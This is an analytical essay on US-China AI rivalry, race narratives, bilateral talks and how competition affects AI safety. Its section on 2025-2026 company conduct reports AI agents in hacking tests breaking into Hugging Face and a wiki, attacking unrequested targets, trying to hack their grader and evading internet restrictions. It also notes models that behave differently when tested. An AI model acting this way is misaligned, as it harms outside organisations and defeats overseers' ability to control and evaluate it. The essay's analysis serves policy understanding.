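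On paper, China's proposals for global AI governance suggest that it isn't seeking sole control. Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals also serve China's interests, because China faces export controls and would gain from a rule against them, and its partners may become customers for Chinese AI. The proposals don't show how China would behave if it were ahead in AI.

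Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This seems right to me, but there is less evidence about China than about the United States. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, points out that China has models it doesn't release, so outsiders know little about what they can do. Chinese officials also debate policy mostly in private, so foreigners might not yet know if those officials had changed their minds about superintelligence six months ago.

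### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the idea of a race to superintelligence between the two countries comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. If he is right, American officials may be responding largely to a story that Americans made up. The story could still come true if China started racing in response to it.

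Ó hÉigeartaigh extended this work with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the chips are down* (2026), which treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the contest. Companies benefit from talk of a race. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if American companies couldn't train on copyrighted material while Chinese ones could, the race was "effectively over". It also asked for relief from state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered a single national framework and warned that with 50 sets of state rules China would "easily catch us in the AI race", according to the White House. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

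But companies use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that the United States must stop selling advanced chips to China to stay ahead, while Nvidia says that the country must keep selling them so that the world continues to build on American technology. They can't both be getting their way, which suggests that companies influence how officials justify a decision more than which decision they make.

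The timing also counts against a purely corporate explanation. Sullivan gave his speech two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of AI companies such as OpenAI. His concern with chips came from an older rivalry with China over technology and military power. AI companies didn't start that rivalry, though they probably turned a race for a technological lead into a race for superintelligence.

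Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China also needs qualifying. Chinese state media and commentators talk about a global AI race. Asia Times reported that in 2026 some of them said Trump had asked for talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. But they seem to mean a race for markets, models and influence. Wu's remarks are the better counterexample, because he named superintelligence as the goal. Even he didn't say that China had to reach it first to be safe, which is the part of the American story that makes it dangerous.

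### The talks between the two governments

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, their last before Trump returned to office. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

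Bessent said at the time of the May summit that China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". Anthropic and Aschenbrenner make the same argument for bargaining from strength. However, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. McGuire and Bessent could both be right if a small lead is enough to start talks but not to get much out of them.

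At their September summit, the two presidents agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but the White House didn't say when it would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

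The incident channel would be useful even if both governments intended to keep competing. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

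On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

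That would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA, no written statement from the meeting mentions it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how either side could check that the other was following it. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten minutes is involved enough.

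On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but again gave no details. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. This was a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in the same week as the announcement, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

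So far, neither country has given up any power through the dialogue. A government that secretly wanted a permanent advantage could have agreed to all of it, both to prevent accidents and to keep its rival calm. An agreement that let inspectors into data centres, or limited how fast either country could build more powerful models, would be much stronger evidence that neither was seeking dominance.

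### What this conduct fits

Most of what the two governments have done makes sense without a plan for permanent advantage.

| Conduct | Permanent advantage | A lead | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on chip sales to China, 2022 | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |
| H200 sales to China | Fits badly | Fits if the best chips stay at home | Fits |
| Promoting exports of American AI | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
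| Leaving frontier AI to private companies | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| China's reluctance to buy H200 chips | Fits only a very long plan | Fits a long competition | Fits Chinese chipmakers' interests |

American chip sales to China are better evidence of whether the United States wants a permanent advantage than American talk of dominance. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that a government wants a permanent advantage. We expect it to talk about dominance 90% of the time if it does, and 60% of the time if it only wants a lead. Hearing such talk raises the chance to 39%. Now suppose the government also sells advanced chips to its main rival, which we would expect 10% of the time if it wants a permanent advantage and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The chance then falls to 14%. These numbers are invented, but almost any reasonable ones would give the sales more weight than the talk.

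Biden seems to me to have sought the largest lead he could get, and his chip limits might have led to more than that if his successors had kept them. Trump seems to want to lead while selling as much as possible. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, has described winning the race as a matter of market share. China seems to want to catch up, depend less on the United States and then lead. Both governments would probably welcome a permanent advantage if it came easily, but that doesn't mean they would make the sacrifices needed to get one.

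The two governments may be holding back simply because they don't believe a permanent advantage is within reach. In August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong. If officials in either country came to believe such an advantage was achievable, their restraint might not last. The budgets, export controls and military programmes already in place would make it easier to start a bid for dominance quickly.

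## How rivalry between states affects the safety of AI

Rivalry can make AI more dangerous even if neither government seeks a permanent advantage. Formal models of an AI race assume that developers in a hurry take fewer safety precautions, so they don't show how this happens in practice or whether treating AI as a security matter could also make developers more careful.

### How rivalry can lower safety

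A race most obviously makes AI less safe by leaving developers less time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues note that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They also point out that advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that passes a quick test may therefore misbehave later, and a developer that expects a rival to release a model next month may not take the time to check for this.

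A company that uses researchers and chips for safety has fewer left to develop its next model, so a race would put pressure on safety work. Companies will still fund the work that makes models follow instructions, because customers want that. The work most at risk is the kind that is useful only if something goes badly wrong, such as studying whether a model would resist a shutdown.

Governments also tend to keep military technology secret, which stops people from learning from mistakes. In 1975, an accident at a reactor near Leningrad exposed dangerous flaws in its design. Soviet secrecy kept the details from the operators of similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl, where the same flaws contributed to the 1986 disaster.

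Rivals also lose the chance to learn from each other's accidents. In March 1961, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. In January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in the pure oxygen of their Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test. NASA already knew that oxygen fires were dangerous, so news of Bondarenko's death might not have saved them, but it would have been another warning.

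Officials also use rivalry as a reason not to regulate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". In September 2026, Trump opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari. Even Amodei, in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies.

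States that think every month counts can see almost any safety rule as too much of a delay. But a month-long test would use up only 11% to 17% of the lead Sacks described, even if all development stopped while it ran. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the burden of safety rules is far too small to decide the race. It estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which it equates to a lead of one to two years.

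### How a security priority can raise safety

Security agencies are better than AI companies at some things, such as counterintelligence. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the companies are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state and would probably need help. A government that sees those models as vital to national security has a reason to provide it. Preventing theft would also improve safety, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and run it without the developer's monitoring.

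Governments also have classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, and without it a company can't easily stop its model from helping someone build one. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to tell worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, the filter was right 96% of the time.

The British and American bodies that test AI both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but they have kept testing advanced models. Officials who doubt that AI could escape human control may still fund tests of whether it can hack a power grid. Those tests also help assess the risk of escape, since an AI that can hack other systems is more likely to be able to get out of the one it runs on.

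A government could also halt a project that its developers wanted to continue. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule, and it still beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. But NASA was responding to deaths that the whole country knew about, while officials in charge of a secret AI project might have to stop it over a danger that few people had seen.

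The effect of government power over AI companies on safety depends on how the government wants to use it, since an agency that can make a company stop its work could also make it speed up. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 a federal cost-cutting drive targeted all government employees still on probation, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. The Pentagon later punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models.

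### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

The leading American AI companies were loosening their safety promises before the summer of 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, saying it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, the clause lets the least careful company influence OpenAI's safety requirements.

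Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it replaced that pledge with a policy of not pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave a careless one to build the most powerful model. But a company that will pause only when it is well ahead won't pause in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners.

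In July, OpenAI lost control of agents in a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded them. Parrack lists several other break-ins over the summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

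OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

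These decisions slowed the companies down and cost them money, so they are good evidence that companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. But most of them came after something had gone wrong, and they didn't hold OpenAI back for long. By December 1, the British institute had already tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not be slower overall. A company that loses one month in six to stoppages does five months of work in those six months. If it ran at 90% of full speed and avoided the stoppages, it would do 5.4 months of work. This assumes that going slower prevents the accidents that cause stoppages, which will depend on what the company does with the extra time.

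Some people in the industry wanted a slowdown that didn't depend on accidents. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, describes the letter, known as "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay followed with a plan in three steps:

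1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

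Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He says today's models offer plenty to study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic has committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, and that OpenAI's Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Letting evaluators in is the easiest step because it doesn't require a company to slow down. Neither company has promised to limit its own pace regardless of what others do.

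### Whether the rival is a country or a company

Most of these decisions seem to have more to do with competition between companies than with China. OpenAI's clause refers to another developer and Anthropic's policy to a competitor, either of which could be Chinese or American. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public.

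The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, so the leading American company could probably delay a model by a month without falling behind a Chinese company, though it might fall behind another American one. Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have most of their present reasons to hurry.

Rivalry between states seems to make AI less safe mainly by discouraging governments from regulating it. A rule that slowed every American AI company equally would solve much of the problem of commercial competition, because none of them would fall behind another American company by following it. Officials reject such a rule because it wouldn't bind China.

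It is hard to know how much of this resistance comes from fear of China. Companies that dislike regulation have good reason to bring China up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang told Trump, just after his inauguration, that America must win the "AI War". It also quotes a warning about Chinese domination from the investor Marc Andreessen's essay against AI safety regulation. Trump has opposed regulation in many industries and might have rejected a slowdown anyway.

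If China were the main obstacle, officials should be more willing to accept rules that don't shrink the American lead, such as outside inspection. The White House accord partly fits this prediction because it includes an external auditor, but it is voluntary.

Rivalry also makes Amodei's third step harder. He wants tighter controls on chips and on copying so that American companies can slow down and still stay ahead of China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China has little reason to join a plan that makes American restraint depend on keeping China behind.

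### What happens in simulation games

An AI race can be simulated as a game, which, unlike a real race, can be repeated to see what changes the result. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep their actions secret. When a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

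In the games, companies almost always race when all research is public. They often stress safety when they talk to governments but neglect it internally. They usually side with their own country. The losing side often uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Governments race through companies in most games, for example by funding them or buying their services, but in a large minority they compete directly.

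In the games, agreements to slow down AI development usually need governments to push them through, and even then teams often cheat. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. Games in which governments stay out don't go well either, because American companies tend to develop advanced AI first, often without solving the safety problems, and China sometimes responds with force. The best outcomes come when players recognise the danger early, build trust over years and agree on strict verification.

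Some of these results follow from the game's rules, which the designers set so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the outcomes of players' actions and later supplied the recollections on which the paper relies. Written records covered only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but not for estimating how often real agreements would.

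In each of RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants play senior American officials responding to a crisis already under way, then discuss what the government should have done beforehand. In the *Infinite Potential* exercise described earlier, the prize players expected affected how much risk they would accept. In *Robot Insurgency*, another exercise from 2025, players faced destructive cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile state or an AI acting on its own was responsible, and the response they favored depended heavily on which they suspected. A government that already sees China as its main rival in AI might be too quick to blame China for an accident. These exercises have no real stakes or comparison group, though, so they are better at showing what officials might overlook than at predicting what they would do.

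Behavioural experiments allow firmer comparisons, because researchers can change one condition at a time and pay people according to the result. Some of the most relevant come from climate research. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each person in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could pay up to €4 a round into a shared fund. Players kept the rest of their money if the fund reached €120, or €20 a player, but risked losing all of it if the fund fell short.

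| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Expected amount left if nobody paid | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, so cooperation was clearly worthwhile only when the risk was 90%, and even then half the groups failed. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a later experiment in which groups usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to pay, but usually failed when they knew only a range.

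AI developers are in the harder position because nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Developers in a race could also win a prize by being the first to act recklessly, which the players in these experiments could not do. The chance of winning that prize would probably make cooperation even harder.

### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Buchanan all want a lead partly so that whoever holds it can slow down. A company or government uses a lead this way only if it holds back work it could have continued, accepts that rivals might gain ground, and takes the time to make its AI safer. Stopping because a model has escaped is sensible, but it is closer to responding to an emergency than to using a lead.

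Two companies delayed releasing models before the race became intense. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it that same month. Both companies gave up some commercial advantage, but neither stopped working on more powerful models. Anthropic's delay also didn't prevent a race, because another company started one.

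The pauses of 2026 come closer to using a lead for safety, since they interrupted training. But two weeks is only about 7% of a seven-month lead over China, and there is little sign that either company paused because it felt far enough ahead. No government has clearly used a lead this way. The Trump administration could have pressed Congress to make companies use some of their lead for safety, but Trump has treated the lead as something to protect.

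Amodei hasn't said how much of the lead he would give up. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

The United States may have more to spend than a count of months suggests. Parrack estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China, while 80,000 Hours puts the figure at about 16. More computing power doesn't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same rule holds at other levels, an American company could divide its computing power in these ways:

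| Share used to make AI more capable | Research speed compared with the Chinese company | Share left for safety and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | 0% |
| 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | The same | 71% |

On these figures, the company could move 43% of its computing power elsewhere and still increase its lead. But if American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by nearly six months a year. Instead, it has stayed at around seven months since 2023.

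ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Copying could explain much of the difference. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as one reason to start with American rules before there is an international agreement.

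According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or automated AI research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for more testing might not reduce it at all, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones. Delays would be more likely to reduce the lead if Chinese companies automated their own research and no longer needed American models. Later releases also wouldn't prevent accidents inside a company, such as when agents still being tested attacked Hugging Face.

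A government bent on dominance would be less willing to slow down, even if it were able to. Suppose a month's delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and the chance of winning by 2 points, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. The delay then prevents an expected loss of 0.2. It also lowers the expected value of winning, by about 0.04 if the government expects its advantage to last two years (worth 1.95, as in the earlier examples) and by 0.4 if it expects a permanent advantage worth 20. A government that expects a permanent advantage would therefore not delay.

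A government seeking dominance would still want some safety work, because an AI that ignored its orders couldn't make it dominant. It would have much less interest in an AI that refused illegal orders, or in letting outsiders inspect its systems. It could therefore spend a great deal on making AI obedient without making it any safer for the people it was used against. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment gives little reason to expect the Pentagon to wait even until its AI is obedient.

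### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals can also reduce the danger by sharing some of their safety research. This cooperation carries risks, since it might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine these risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They find that two areas may be suitable for cooperation, namely methods for verifying what developers are doing and shared protocols for developing and using AI safely.

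Verification is a good subject for joint research because each side has to trust the method. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether they could check that tests stayed below an agreed size. Neither side had to hand over its weapon designs. The two countries had signed the treaty setting that limit in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. For AI, researchers might work together on ways to confirm that a data centre had kept within a limit on computing power without revealing the model inside it.

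Protocols could cover how to isolate an agent during a hacking test, or whom to warn if it escapes. OpenAI has learned a lot about this from its own accident, and telling Chinese companies how its barriers failed could help them avoid a similar one. OpenAI would have to leave out details that would help someone attack its systems.

Some other safety work is riskier to share. A test of whether a model can help design a dangerous virus needs hard questions on the subject, and the correct answers could help someone make one. Each government would also learn from the results what the other's models could do. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Those are probably safer to start with than the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, unless the two governments can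 agree on tests that don't reveal how to do the dangerous things they measure.
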